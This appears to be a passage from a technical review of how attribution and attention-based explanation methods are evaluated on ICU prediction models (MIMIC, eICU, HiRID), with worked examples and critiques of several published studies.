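Fan and colleagues did not retrain their models, so unrealistic records may have distorted their scores too. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a trained network's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 64%. The altered photographs still contained much of the information needed to classify them, so most of the fall came from their being unlike the photographs the first network was trained on.

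Hooker and colleagues' method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes an explanation's highest-ranked inputs from both the training and test data, trains a new model, and measures how much worse it performs. Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar records, but the test now measures whether the removed inputs contained information that the remaining inputs could not replace. If a model relies on hemoglobin, a faithful explanation will rank hemoglobin first, but after its removal a retrained model can use hematocrit and predict just as well, so the faithful explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they test a different model from the one explained, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset.

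Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, the journal version of *MIMIC-IF*, applied ROAR to mortality prediction. They used the first 24 hours of 43,005 ICU stays, with 164 variables per hour, and compared 11 methods on five models. They removed between 10% and 100% of each record and measured the area under the resulting curve of AUROC, so a lower number means a better explanation:

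| Method | LSTM | TCN | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.915 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.910 | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| Occlusion | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.917 | 0.920 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.883 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.863 |
| Feature ablation | 0.811 | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| ArchDetect | 0.774 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.805 |

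(A TCN, or temporal convolutional network, looks for patterns in short stretches of time. IMV-LSTM is a recurrent network with built-in attention.)

ArchDetect starts with every input at the baseline, switches one to the patient's value, divides the change in the prediction by the change in the input, and squares the result. In the example with lactate and blood pressure, it gives 0.10² = 0.01 for lactate and 0.05² = 0.0025 for pressure, and does not account for their interaction. It is odd that such a crude method clearly outperformed the others. ArchDetect used a baseline of zero, while the other methods that need a baseline used random numbers between 0 and 1 by default. Yan Liu, one of the study's authors, also co-developed ArchDetect.

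The gap between feature ablation and occlusion is more surprising, because the methods differ only in whether they mask one input at a time or a block. Feature ablation performs almost as well as the best method, while occlusion does no better than chance. Settings such as block size may matter more here than the choice of method.

ROAR also gives better scores to certain patterns of removal, regardless of the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half of each bird photograph was erased as randomly scattered pixels, but 28% when the same amount was erased as one randomly placed block. Blurring the attributions, which can't add any information about the model, improved the ROAR score in 150 of 162 comparisons. Song and colleagues tested only images, but in ICU data scattered removal likewise leaves carried-forward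 copies of a blood test in place, so a method that scores a variable similarly at all hours would have an advantage.

The two MIMIC-IV studies produced conflicting results on Shapley values. In Fan and colleagues' study, Kernel SHAP beat random rankings in all nine pairings and DeepLIFT in six. In Meng and colleagues' study, Shapley sampling was no better than random on most models and usually worse than DeepLIFT. The studies used different approximations, patients and tests, so neither refutes the other, but a general ranking of methods should have held despite these differences. Integrated gradients did reasonably well in both studies, except on the TCN. The results on attention are compatible. IMV-LSTM's raw attention weights scored 0.892, better than random but worse than integrated gradients, which supports Chefer and colleagues' argument for combining attention with gradients.

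### Lactate, ethnicity and age

Meng and colleagues also compared ArchDetect's rankings with medical knowledge. Six standard severity scores use 37 of the variables. ArchDetect ranked 26 of those 37 in the top 50 for at least one model, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Lactate was in the top 50 for IMV-LSTM, the most accurate model (AUROC 0.955), but not for any of the other four. The researchers treat this as a failing of the weaker models, which is plausible. A low rank for lactate is therefore no evidence against an explanation, since the model may have made little use of it.

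Meng and colleagues then averaged the attributions within groups of patients. The models appeared to rely on ethnicity most for White patients, on gender most for men, and on age most for patients aged 78 or over. The pattern was similar across four models and different methods. The age result has an obvious medical reason, but they found the ethnicity result hard to explain and suggested that unmeasured factors might be involved.

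Differences in reliance are separate from differences in accuracy. Among all patients, AUROC differed by at most 0.08 between groups defined by the same attribute. It was lower in groups with higher death rates (a correlation of −0.92), and the largest gap rose to 0.11 among patients with blood cancers or metastatic cancer.

The result on ethnicity may come from how the categories were numbered. The study counts ethnicity as one variable, which suggests that the models received it as a single number. If the numbers follow alphabetical order, as they do in many programs, White has the highest number of the five ethnic groups and male has a higher number than female. White and male patients would then be furthest from a baseline near zero, and methods that multiply by the distance from the baseline would tend to give them larger attributions, whatever the model had learned about ethnicity.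 Renumbering the categories, retraining the models and repeating the analysis would show whether the numbering causes the pattern.

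## Whether explanations agree across models and from one moment to the next

Researchers can compare explanations with each other instead of removing inputs. This avoids creating unrealistic records, but disagreements are hard to interpret. Explanations of two models may differ because one explanation is wrong or because the models work differently.

### Four models of the same patients

In *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022) trained four models on eICU data to predict death in hospital. They included adults with a single ICU stay of at least 24 hours, of whom 10.2% died. The models used nearly the same inputs as the APACHE IV score. For each vital sign and blood test, they received only the most abnormal value from the first 24 hours.

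Two of the models are collections of decision trees. A random forest trains its trees separately and combines their votes, while AdaBoost trains them in sequence and gives more weight to the cases the previous tree got wrong. The other two are logistic regression and naive Bayes, which treats each input as independent evidence. The team explained all four with SHAP, the standard software for estimating Shapley values.

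| Model | AUROC | High temperature pushes toward | Low white cell count pushes toward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 0.871 | Survival | Death |
| AdaBoost | 0.863 | Survival | Death |
| Logistic regression | 0.855 | Survival | Survival |
| Naive Bayes | 0.816 | Death | Death, very slightly |

APACHE IV itself scored 0.860 on the same patients. The most important inputs are mostly the same across the four models. The Glasgow Coma Scale ranks first in all but AdaBoost, and age and ventilation rank high in all four.

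The models can disagree about the direction of an effect. In the first three, a temperature below about 36°C raises the predicted risk and a higher one lowers it, even if it is a dangerous fever. Naive Bayes is the only model in which both extremes raise the risk. One patient in the test set had a temperature of 40.6°C and survived. The fever was the second-strongest reason to predict survival in the random forest and the logistic regression, but the strongest reason to predict death in naive Bayes.

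Naive Bayes has the lowest AUROC but treats temperature in the most medically sensible way. It isn't sensible overall, though, because its prediction for a second patient, who died, relied entirely on a high bilirubin (a sign of liver trouble). Stenwig and colleagues consider that too little information to say anything meaningful about the patient.

The sizes of the SHAP values are not comparable between these models. Nearly all of AdaBoost's predictions lie between 0.48 and 0.51, so a contribution of 0.01 is large in AdaBoost but negligible in the random forest. The random forest also overestimates some risks, since only 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 60% died. The team left the models uncalibrated to make such differences visible.

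### Did SHAP fail, or did the models differ?

Stenwig and colleagues conclude that models can treat the same inputs differently and still perform about equally well. Under this interpretation, SHAP correctly showed differences between the models that the AUROC did not reveal. Alternatively, SHAP may have misdescribed one or more of the models.

For two of the models, the formulas support the first reading. A logistic regression has one coefficient per numerical input, so its predicted risk can only rise steadily or fall steadily with temperature. If cold patients die more often than warm ones, the coefficient will probably be negative, and the model then has to treat 40.6°C as more reassuring than 37°C. Naive Bayes, in its usual form for numerical inputs, fits one bell curve to the temperatures of the survivors (mean $\mu_0$, standard deviation $\sigma_0$) and another to those of the patients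 who died ($\mu_1$, $\sigma_1$). A temperature $x$ then adds this much to the log-odds of death:

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(x-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{(x-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma_1^2}.$$

In an invented example, survivors average 36.6°C with a standard deviation of 0.8, and patients who died average 36.2°C with a standard deviation of 1.4. The expression is −0.6 at 36.6°C and about +7 at both 33°C and 40.6°C. Very low and very high temperatures both count as evidence of death because they are more common among patients who died. So two models can learn opposite effects of fever from the same data, and an explanation method that showed the same effect for both would be wrong.

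This does not explain the results for the random forest and AdaBoost, which can represent a risk that rises at both high and low temperatures. Their training data may have included too few patients with very high fevers. Or feverish patients in eICU may really have survived more often, perhaps because their illness was treatable. Stenwig and colleagues do not identify the cause.

SHAP could also have misled the reader about the random forest. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example in which a SHAP plot suggests that a patient's predicted risk rises with age, although the prediction falls when only age changes. This can happen when inputs interact. Suppose a model's predicted risk rises with age from 0.10 to 0.40 in patients without shock, but falls from 0.60 to 0.50 in patients with shock. For an old patient in shock, compared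 with a baseline of a young patient without shock, age adds 0.30 if it changes before shock does and subtracts 0.10 if it changes after. Its Shapley value is the average, +0.10, even though a young patient in shock has a higher predicted risk than an old one. The interaction also affects the score for shock, which is 0.50 for the young patient in shock and 0.30 for the old one.

The arithmetic is correct here too, but the natural reading of it ("this patient's age raised the risk") is false. A random forest can produce this reversal, but naive Bayes can't, because in naive Bayes the direction of one input's effect never depends on the other inputs. One can test for it by changing the feverish patient's temperature from 40.6°C to 37°C, keeping the other inputs fixed, and seeing whether the forest's prediction rises or falls.

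The team also calculated the values differently for different types of model. They used exact methods for the trees, an estimate from 1,000 samples for naive Bayes, and a version that allows for correlation between inputs for the logistic regression. That version can attribute to temperature some of the effect of other inputs that vary with it. Some of the difference between the curves may therefore come from how the values were calculated.

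The statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to cases where several distinct models describe the same data equally well. It can occur even among models of the same type. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compared SHAP rankings within an ensemble. On data from the Framingham heart study, one model ranked diastolic and systolic blood pressure as the two most important inputs, while some of the others ranked them at the bottom. Correlated inputs such as systolic and mean blood pressure make such disagreements worse, because SHAP can divide the credit between them arbitrarily, as Wang, Song and Wang warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (2026).

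*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) reviews one response, which is to find all the models of a given type that predict nearly as well as the best one and report the range of each variable's importance across them. This is a good way to learn which variables the data support. It is less useful to a physician who has received an alert and wants to know why the one model the hospital runs raised it.

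### SHAP and Deep Taylor on Australian hospital data

In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared three explanation methods on data from two Queensland hospitals. The tasks were to predict whether an adult on a general ward would set off a deterioration alarm within eight hours and whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. The methods were SHAP, logistic regression coefficients, and Deep Taylor decomposition, which passes a neural network's prediction back through its layers and gives only positive scores. Agreement on the most important inputs was "generally poor to moderate".

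However, both the explanation method and the model vary in this comparison. The coefficients belong to the logistic regression, Deep Taylor works only on the neural network, and the SHAP values seem to come from a third model made of decision trees. The explanations could therefore differ even if each is faithful to its own model.

A companion study by much of the same team helps to separate the two. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, applied SHAP to both the trees and a neural network. Counting the inputs that the published top-five lists have in common, from the first of five training runs, gives:

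| What differs between the two explanations | Ward alarm | Readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method only (SHAP and Deep Taylor on the network) | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Model only (SHAP on the network and on the trees) | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Both (Deep Taylor on the network, SHAP on the trees) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

For the ward alarm, the two methods gave the same five inputs, in a different order, when applied to the same network. In the 2024 paper, which used another type of network, SHAP and Deep Taylor had only two of five inputs in common. These counts are tiny and come from averaged rankings, but they suggest that a good part of the reported disagreement between methods came from differences between the models.

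Agreement is lower for individual patients. Among correct predictions of a ward alarm, all the methods ranked the same input first 84% of the time, but they had the same top two only 20% of the time and the same top three less than 3% of the time. For readmission, they agreed on the top input in 55% of cases. This test is strict because it counts the current oxygen saturation and its recent minimum as different inputs. Counting inputs from the same vital sign as matching gave 82%, which is odd because a looser definition of agreement should not give a figure lower than 84%.

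On the ward data, the network and the trees agreed on the sign of the leading input's SHAP value 99% of the time, but across all inputs they agreed only 58% of the time. A long list of contributing factors will therefore include many whose direction depends on which model the hospital uses.

Explanations can vary because the models differ or because two methods divide the credit for an interaction between features differently. In those cases, the variability doesn't support Brankovic and colleagues' inference that at least some of the explanations are incorrect.

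The ward data allow a rarer check, because the hospital's system recorded which vital sign set off each alarm. The top-ranked input matched that vital sign in 48% of correct predictions for SHAP on the trees, 69% for SHAP on the network and 73% for Deep Taylor. Much of the trees' low score comes from patients whose top input was administrative, such as length of stay, and so couldn't match a vital sign. Without those patients, all three combinations matched in 75 to 80% of cases. The check measures plausibility more than faithfulness. If a rising heart rate led the model to predict an alarm, and low blood pressure then set it off, a faithful explanation would rank heart rate first and be counted as a miss.

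Clinicians may be less troubled than researchers when explanations disagree. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed 14 ICU doctors and nurses conflicting explanations of the same alerts. The disagreement did not worry them much as long as the alert was accurate, and one senior doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. But every alert in the exercise was correct, so the interviews can't show what happens when a strange explanation is the only hint that an alert is false.

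Studies on MIMIC, including the one by Fan and colleagues, have mostly compared the methods' faithfulness rather than their agreement with one another. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) compares top-ten lists for mortality predictions on MIMIC-IV's emergency-department data, but the lists come from different ways of estimating Shapley values and related scores. The comparison therefore tests the estimation more than the choice between methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients.

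### A new map every five minutes

The mortality models make one prediction per patient, so each patient has one attribution map, a grid that scores every variable at every hour. A monitoring model makes a new prediction whenever new data arrive. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) applied 14 explanation methods to such a model.

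They used HiRID, the Swiss database, and a standard task in which a model predicts every five minutes whether the patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. Circulatory failure means a lactate above 2 mmol/L combined with either a mean blood pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with a drug that supports the circulation. They designed their network, a small Transformer variant called CrossFormer, to use only current and past data. It had an AUROC of 0.972.

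A week contains 2,016 five-minute steps, so a map covering 231 variables has 465,696 scores. Each step's prediction has its own map, which brings a full explanation of one patient's week to about 939 million scores. There is no obvious way to combine the maps. Yadav and Subbian mention averaging them or merging them over a rolling window, but it isn't clear that either is right.

The researchers examined two consecutive steps for each of two patients. The maps from the gradient, SHAP, occlusion and ablation methods changed sharply within five minutes. They count this as a failure, because a patient already in circulatory failure should not change much in that time.

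Some of the change may come from how they compared the maps. Take a made-up model that uses the last three hours of lactate. Each mmol/L above a baseline of 1 adds 0.06 to the risk if it is in the current hour, 0.03 if it is an hour old and 0.01 if it is two hours old. The patient's lactate stays at 4:

| Prediction made at | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 | Hour 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hour 6 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 | – |
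| Hour 7 | – | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The score for hour 6 has halved even though the patient, the model and the prediction have not changed. The maps are identical if they are aligned by the age of each reading. Yadav and Subbian also found that the gradient and SHAP methods put most of the attribution on the current step and almost none on earlier steps. Two such maps made at different hours will look completely different when compared by clock time, even if both give the most weight to the latest blood pressure and lactate.

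They also consider it a flaw that the explanations give no importance to earlier measurements, since this gives no insight into what led up to the event. But the explanations could be describing the model accurately. Circulatory failure is defined by lactate, blood pressure and drugs, and a model given the latest values of all three may gain little from older ones.

The most serious finding is that occlusion, ablation and permutation methods assigned importance to observations made after the prediction. If the network can't use future data, changing a later observation leaves the prediction unchanged, so that observation's score must be zero. Even then, occlusion could give it a nonzero score by replacing a block of time that spans the present and the future and giving the whole block one score. Ablation replaces one value at a time, so either the software computed something else or the network's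 protection against future data leaks. CrossFormer groups neighbouring time steps into segments, which would be a natural place for a leak. Altering the data after a given step and rerunning the network would show whether it leaks.

### What learned masks change

Yadav and Subbian prefer Dynamask and ExtrMask, the methods that learn which parts of a record to keep. Both produce one map for the whole week instead of one per prediction. For the two patients, these maps varied less from step to step, and the scores rose as the onset of failure approached.

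A single map removes the problem of combining thousands of them, but it shows only which observations the network needs to reproduce its predictions over the whole week. It can't show which ones mattered at 10:00 and no longer mattered at 10:05. Dynamask penalizes jumps, so much of the smoothness is by design.

The other methods that produce one map did less well. FIT's scores changed abruptly. Temporal Integrated Gradients, which adapts integrated gradients to sequences, concentrated its scores on one or two variables. RETAIN gave high scores mainly after the failure had begun, but it is a neural network with its own attention, so its scores describe that network, not CrossFormer.

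Two patients are enough to show that a problem can occur, but not how common it is or how 14 methods rank. The researchers chose the second patient to check that the first wasn't a fluke. Both are unusual in having complete data for seven days and more than one period of failure. The maps were also compared by eye. A correlation between neighbouring maps, lined up by the age of the readings, could be computed for a large sample of the 5,069 stays in the test set.

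It would also help to run the explanation method twice on the same time step. GradientSHAP draws random samples, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different maps, and only a larger change between steps can be attributed to the passage of time. Integrated gradients involves no sampling, so random variation between runs can't explain the jumps in its maps.

### Whether a faithful explanation has to be smooth

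The argument for smooth explanations is that a patient's condition usually changes gradually. But a faithful explanation must reflect the model, whose prediction may jump when a blood test comes back and several inputs change at once. The invented patient's lactate goes from 4.0 to 2.1 between one hour and the next because nobody measured it between the two tests. A faithful map should jump there as well, and a method that penalises jumps will tend to spread the change over hours when no new data arrived.

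A network can also react erratically to small changes in its inputs, and somebody debugging it needs to see this fault. Yadav and Subbian describe their purpose as model development and debugging, but a smoothed explanation may hide such faults from the developer. Smoothness is reasonable for a bedside display, where flickering explanations would be useless, but it is better to smooth the display openly than to build smoothness into the explanation method and treat the result as more faithful.

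Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, found similar results on MIMIC-III. They adapted 14 methods to explain changes in a prediction, and integrated gradients typically did better than newer methods, including learned masks. This doesn't independently confirm the earlier results for TIMING, because the teams overlap and the main score is again CPD. But they improved the test by replacing removed values with the previous reading. On a measure of how unrealistic the altered records were, this replacement scored 0.093, while zeros scored 0.840. The CPD of their own method fell from 28.1 with zeros to 13.0 with the previous reading, so more than half of the higher figure depended on using zeros.

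### Explaining the change itself

A sepsis risk of 50% is an improvement if it was 90% an hour ago and a deterioration if it was 10%, so Kim and colleagues explain changes in a prediction. Subtracting one map from the next fails to explain the change when the maps are learned masks. If lactate has a mask value of 1 at both times, the difference is zero, even if a fall in lactate caused the whole improvement.

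For methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP, with a fixed baseline, the differences between the attributions at two times add up to the change in the prediction. Kim and colleagues prove that this total has three parts, which come from new observations, older observations whose influence has changed, and observations that have dropped out of the model's window.

In the three-hour lactate model, suppose the reading at hour 7 is 2 instead of 4. The predicted risk falls from 0.35 to 0.23. The new reading contributes +0.06, hours 5 and 6 contribute −0.06 and −0.09, and the loss of hour 4 contributes −0.03. These scores add up to −0.12, which matches the fall in risk, but the new reading has a positive score even though it indicates improvement, because 2 is still above the baseline. The explanation makes sense only after the reader adds up all the lactate scores.

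*DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing the prediction with what it would have been without the newest measurements. The method replaces those measurements with the previous values and uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the newly measured variables. In the example, it compares a lactate of 2 with a carried-forward 4, so the new reading gets the full −0.12. On MIMIC-III, in a task that repeatedly predicts whether a patient will soon die, the paper reports up to 62% better explanation scores than existing methods and a third less computing time.

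DeltaSHAP gives carried-forward values a score of zero, which suits ICU data, but it can explain only the effect of new measurements. If nobody has measured anything in the past hour and the predicted risk rises because the network responds late to an earlier result, every variable gets a score of zero.

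## Explaining length of stay with a graph model and asking six ICU physicians

Attribution methods explain a model after it has been trained. In *An Explainable AI Approach using Graph Learning*, Guo, Bardhan and colleagues (2025) instead built a length-of-stay model whose own calculations serve as the explanation. It predicts whether a patient will leave the ICU within seven days and produces a graph of the inputs that supposedly mattered for that patient, alone and in pairs. The researchers then asked six ICU physicians what they thought of the results.

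### How 47 inputs become a graph

The data are 22,243 MIMIC-III stays, one per patient, each at least two days long. From the first 48 hours, Guo and colleagues take 47 types of input:

- seven administrative facts, such as age, insurance and type of ICU
- 18 broad diagnosis categories, which hospital coders assign only after discharge
- eight vital signs, averaged over two-hour intervals
- 14 summaries of the drugs given

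The drug summaries began as daily doses in 178 categories. The researchers compressed them into seven combinations per day and named each one after the drugs with the largest weights in it, for example "nutritional and anti-inflammatory agents".

Each input becomes a node in a graph. The network turns every input into a list of 64 numbers, using an LSTM for the vital signs and simpler layers for the rest. It then connects every node to itself and to all the others, which gives 47 × 47 = 2,209 edges.

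The model then applies attention twice. First, each node $i$ replaces its list $h_i$ with a weighted mix of the lists of all nodes. After that, a second set of weights combines the updated nodes into one list for the whole patient, from which a final layer makes the prediction:

$$h'_i = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_j \alpha_{ji} W h_j\Bigr), \qquad h_{\text{patient}} = \sum_i \beta_i h'_i .$$

The weights $\alpha_{ji}$ into each node add up to 1, and so do the $\beta_i$. Guo and colleagues define the importance of node $i$ as $\beta_i$ and the importance of the edge from $j$ to $i$ as the product $\alpha_{ji}\beta_i$. They interpret that product as the importance of the interaction between the two inputs.

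A made-up model with three inputs shows the arithmetic. The node weights are 0.6 for a respiratory diagnosis, 0.3 for age and 0.1 for heart rate:

| Receiving node | From diagnosis | From age | From heart rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis (0.6) | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Age (0.3) | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 |
| Heart rate (0.1) | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
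| Total sent | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

The weights of the nine edges add up to 1. The diagnosis has the largest node weight, but half of what its node passes on comes from age. Adding up the columns instead puts age first with 0.53 and gives the diagnosis only 0.30.

This also happens with a real patient in the paper, a 46-year-old man in the surgical ICU. His respiratory diagnosis received 71.81% of the node attention. Of this, 17.954 points came from his age, 17.954 from nutritional and anti-inflammatory drugs, and 15.629 from painkillers and other drugs that act on the nervous system. So at most 20.3 of the 71.8 points came from the diagnosis itself. A physician who reads "respiratory diagnosis: 72%" would misunderstand where the information came from.

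### Which patients have a short stay

Guo and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary neural network and an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. All three had an AUROC of 0.824. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.810, and logistic regression had 0.729.

These are decent results, but some of the other scores make the models look better than they are. About 71% of the patients left within seven days. Predicting this for every patient would give an F1 of 0.832, slightly better than the graph model's 0.829, and an accuracy of 71%, compared with the model's 77%. When the researchers predicted length of stay as a number, the average error exceeded five days, and they concluded that such predictions have no practical relevance in a clinic.

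Models with equal AUROCs can also give the same patient very different probabilities. All three models correctly predicted that the 46-year-old man would stay longer than a week, but the EBM gave him a 34.2% chance of leaving within seven days, the graph model 8.5% and the neural network 4.6%.

Guo and colleagues included patients who died in the ICU, so a death on day four counts as a discharge within seven days. They want hospitals to use the prediction to send specialised care teams early to patients facing a long stay, especially those at risk. A patient who is about to die could get a high probability of a short stay and be passed over. The explanation would not reveal this, because attention weights have no sign and do not show whether an input pointed to recovery or death. Removing the deaths would create another problem, because the model would learn only from survivors, and nobody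 can tell at hour 48 who will survive. Predicting death and live discharge as separate outcomes would avoid both problems.

The data probably include newborns. The paper mentions no age limit, and it reports a mean age of 55.5 years with a standard deviation of 27.6, and a mean heart rate of 94. Adults in MIMIC-III have a median age of 65.8, and a newborn's heart beats about 140 times a minute, so all three figures would fit if roughly one patient in eight were a newborn. Premature babies can spend weeks in intensive care for reasons that don't apply to adults. Age and heart rate may therefore be so important in this model partly because they distinguish babies from adults.

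### Whether an edge is an interaction

The main argument for the graph model is that it finds interactions that other methods miss. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as with lactate and blood pressure in the earlier two-input example. Ordinary Shapley values split an interaction's effect between the inputs involved. Faith-SHAP, an extension that also scores pairs, reports that effect separately.

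An EBM has pair terms in the model itself. It belongs to the family of generalized additive models (GAMs), which in their basic form have only the single-input curves $f_i$. With $p$ as the predicted probability,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

The explanation is the list of terms, which add up exactly to the log-odds. For the 46-year-old man, the respiratory diagnosis contributed −0.32, which multiplies the odds of leaving within a week by $e^{-0.32} = 0.73$. If the probability had been 50% without this term, the term would lower it to 42%.

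The EBM and Faith-SHAP, which was applied to the neural network, found only weak interactions. The EBM's strongest pair had an average importance of 0.040, against 0.569 for the respiratory diagnosis. Faith-SHAP's strongest pair had 0.0002, against 0.035 for the diagnosis. The graph model's strongest edge was much larger relative to the respiratory node, at 0.030 against 0.115.

Guo and colleagues see this as a weakness of the other methods. An EBM does treat interactions as secondary, because it fits the single inputs first and looks for pairs only in what remains. But this order makes sense, because it gives a pair credit only for what the two inputs can't explain separately. It also didn't lower the EBM's AUROC.

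The paper's own statistical test suggests that the interactions are small. A logistic regression on the ten inputs with the most attention had a McFadden R-squared (a measure of fit) of 0.218, and adding the ten strongest interactions raised it to 0.228. With this many patients, even a gain of 0.01 is highly statistically significant. Four of the ten interactions involve drug groups that are not among the ten single inputs, so part of the gain may come from the drugs' individual effects rather than from interactions.

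A more basic problem is that $\alpha_{ji}\beta_i$ measures how much of one node's list the network mixes into another's, which is different from interaction. A network could mix age into the diagnosis node and then add up the result, so that age had the same effect with or without the diagnosis, and the edge from age to diagnosis would still have a large weight. The real network has nonlinear layers and can represent interactions, but the edge weights do not show whether it does.

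The attention formula also restricts which pairs can stand out. The weight on sender $j$ at receiver $i$ depends on a score of the form

$$e_{ji} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(p_i + q_j),$$

where $p_i$ depends only on the receiver and $q_j$ only on the sender. LeakyReLU is an increasing function, so the sender with the highest $q_j$ gets the largest weight at every node. The model computes four such sets of weights in parallel (four attention "heads"), each with one favourite sender per patient. It can't learn within one head that age matters for the lungs and temperature for the heart.

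The published numbers fit this well. Only four senders appear in the ten strongest average interactions: age, body temperature and two drug groups. Age's share of a node, calculated by dividing the average edge weight by the node weight, is 24.7% for respiratory diagnoses and mental disorders and 24.5% for injuries, though only 15% for heart rate. For the 46-year-old man, age and the first drug group each supplied exactly a quarter of the respiratory node. This would happen if one of the four heads put all its weight on age and another put all its weight on those drugs. In that case, "age and respiratory diagnosis" ranks high because the model sends age nearly everywhere and the respiratory node has the largest weight, so the ranking is not evidence that the model found a special connection between age and the lungs.

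Guo and colleagues also tested whether interactions help separate patients with short stays from those with long ones. They reduced each patient's importance scores to a point on a two-dimensional map and calculated a separation index that runs from 0 to 1. On one map, adding the top 30 interactions to the top 30 inputs raised the index from 0.097 to 0.171. Over ten training runs, the average gain was between 0.029 and 0.052, depending on the settings. For the EBM and Faith-SHAP, the average gain was between −0.017 and 0.003.

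The gain is consistent, but it is weak evidence about which explanation is better. An EBM's single-input terms already account for most of its prediction, so the pairs can add little. Attention weights are unsigned and do not add up to the prediction, which leaves more room for improvement. Comparing the methods' total separation would be fairer, but the paper reports only the gains for the other two. Even then, a method could score well by giving the prediction itself as its explanation.

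The graph model is much faster than the post-hoc methods. It explained the prediction for a patient in under 0.1 seconds, as did the EBM. Faith-SHAP took 20 seconds, and integrated Hessians, which extends integrated gradients to pairs of inputs, took up to four minutes.

### "Correct by design"

Guo and colleagues removed diagnoses and looked at how the explanation changed. Without the respiratory diagnosis, age became the most important node, while removing diseases of the blood-forming organs changed little. This shows that the explanation responds to the data. They did not test whether removing the inputs with the most attention changes the prediction. They consider a test of faithfulness unnecessary because the explanation comes from the model itself, which they say makes its correctness "inherently assured".

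The model uses the attention weights to compute its prediction, but a large weight on a small number contributes little. Suppose a respiratory node has a weight of 0.7 and an age node 0.3, and the final layer converts their lists into 0.1 and 2.0. The respiratory node then contributes 0.07 and the age node 0.60, so the respiratory node accounts for about 10% of the effect despite having 70% of the attention.

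Researchers on language models have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions since Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the idea on text classifiers in *Attention is not Explanation*. Two of their tasks used MIMIC-III discharge summaries, one to recognise patients with a diabetes code and the other to tell acute from chronic anemia. They compared the attention weights of a bidirectional LSTM with two other measures of each word's importance, gradients and the effect of deleting the word. On the two medical tasks, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.38 to 0.47, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

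They then shuffled the attention weights, or searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In many cases, across all their datasets, the prediction barely changed. Patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words reveal the diagnosis, and moving attention off those words changed the prediction a lot.

Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM was the cause, because it mixes information from the whole text into every position before the model applies attention. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anemia. Like the LSTM, the graph model mixes its inputs, all 47 of them, before it computes the node weights.

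Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the experiment with altered weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing those weights by hand produces a combination that training might never reach. They also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

Their own tests had mixed results. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia, so attention helped on both tasks. They then gave the attention weights to a simpler model that saw each word in isolation. On diabetes, the original weights led to an F1 of 0.753, while weights from a model trained to attend differently led to only 0.503. On anemia, the two sets of weights were equally useful (0.931 and 0.932), even though they offered different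 explanations.

Later work also measures faithfulness. Feng, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks*, predicted death in 614 MIMIC-III stays of patients with bleeding in the brain. Replacing the inputs that received the most attention with random values lowered the AUROC by 0.36, from 0.85 to about chance, so attention clearly found inputs that mattered. Doing the same with SHAP's top inputs lowered it by 0.40. SHAP therefore did better on this measure, although the paper concludes that attention is consistently better. *CVTA* (2026), which masks the variables with the most and least attention in a model of irregular time series, also concludes that its weights are faithful.

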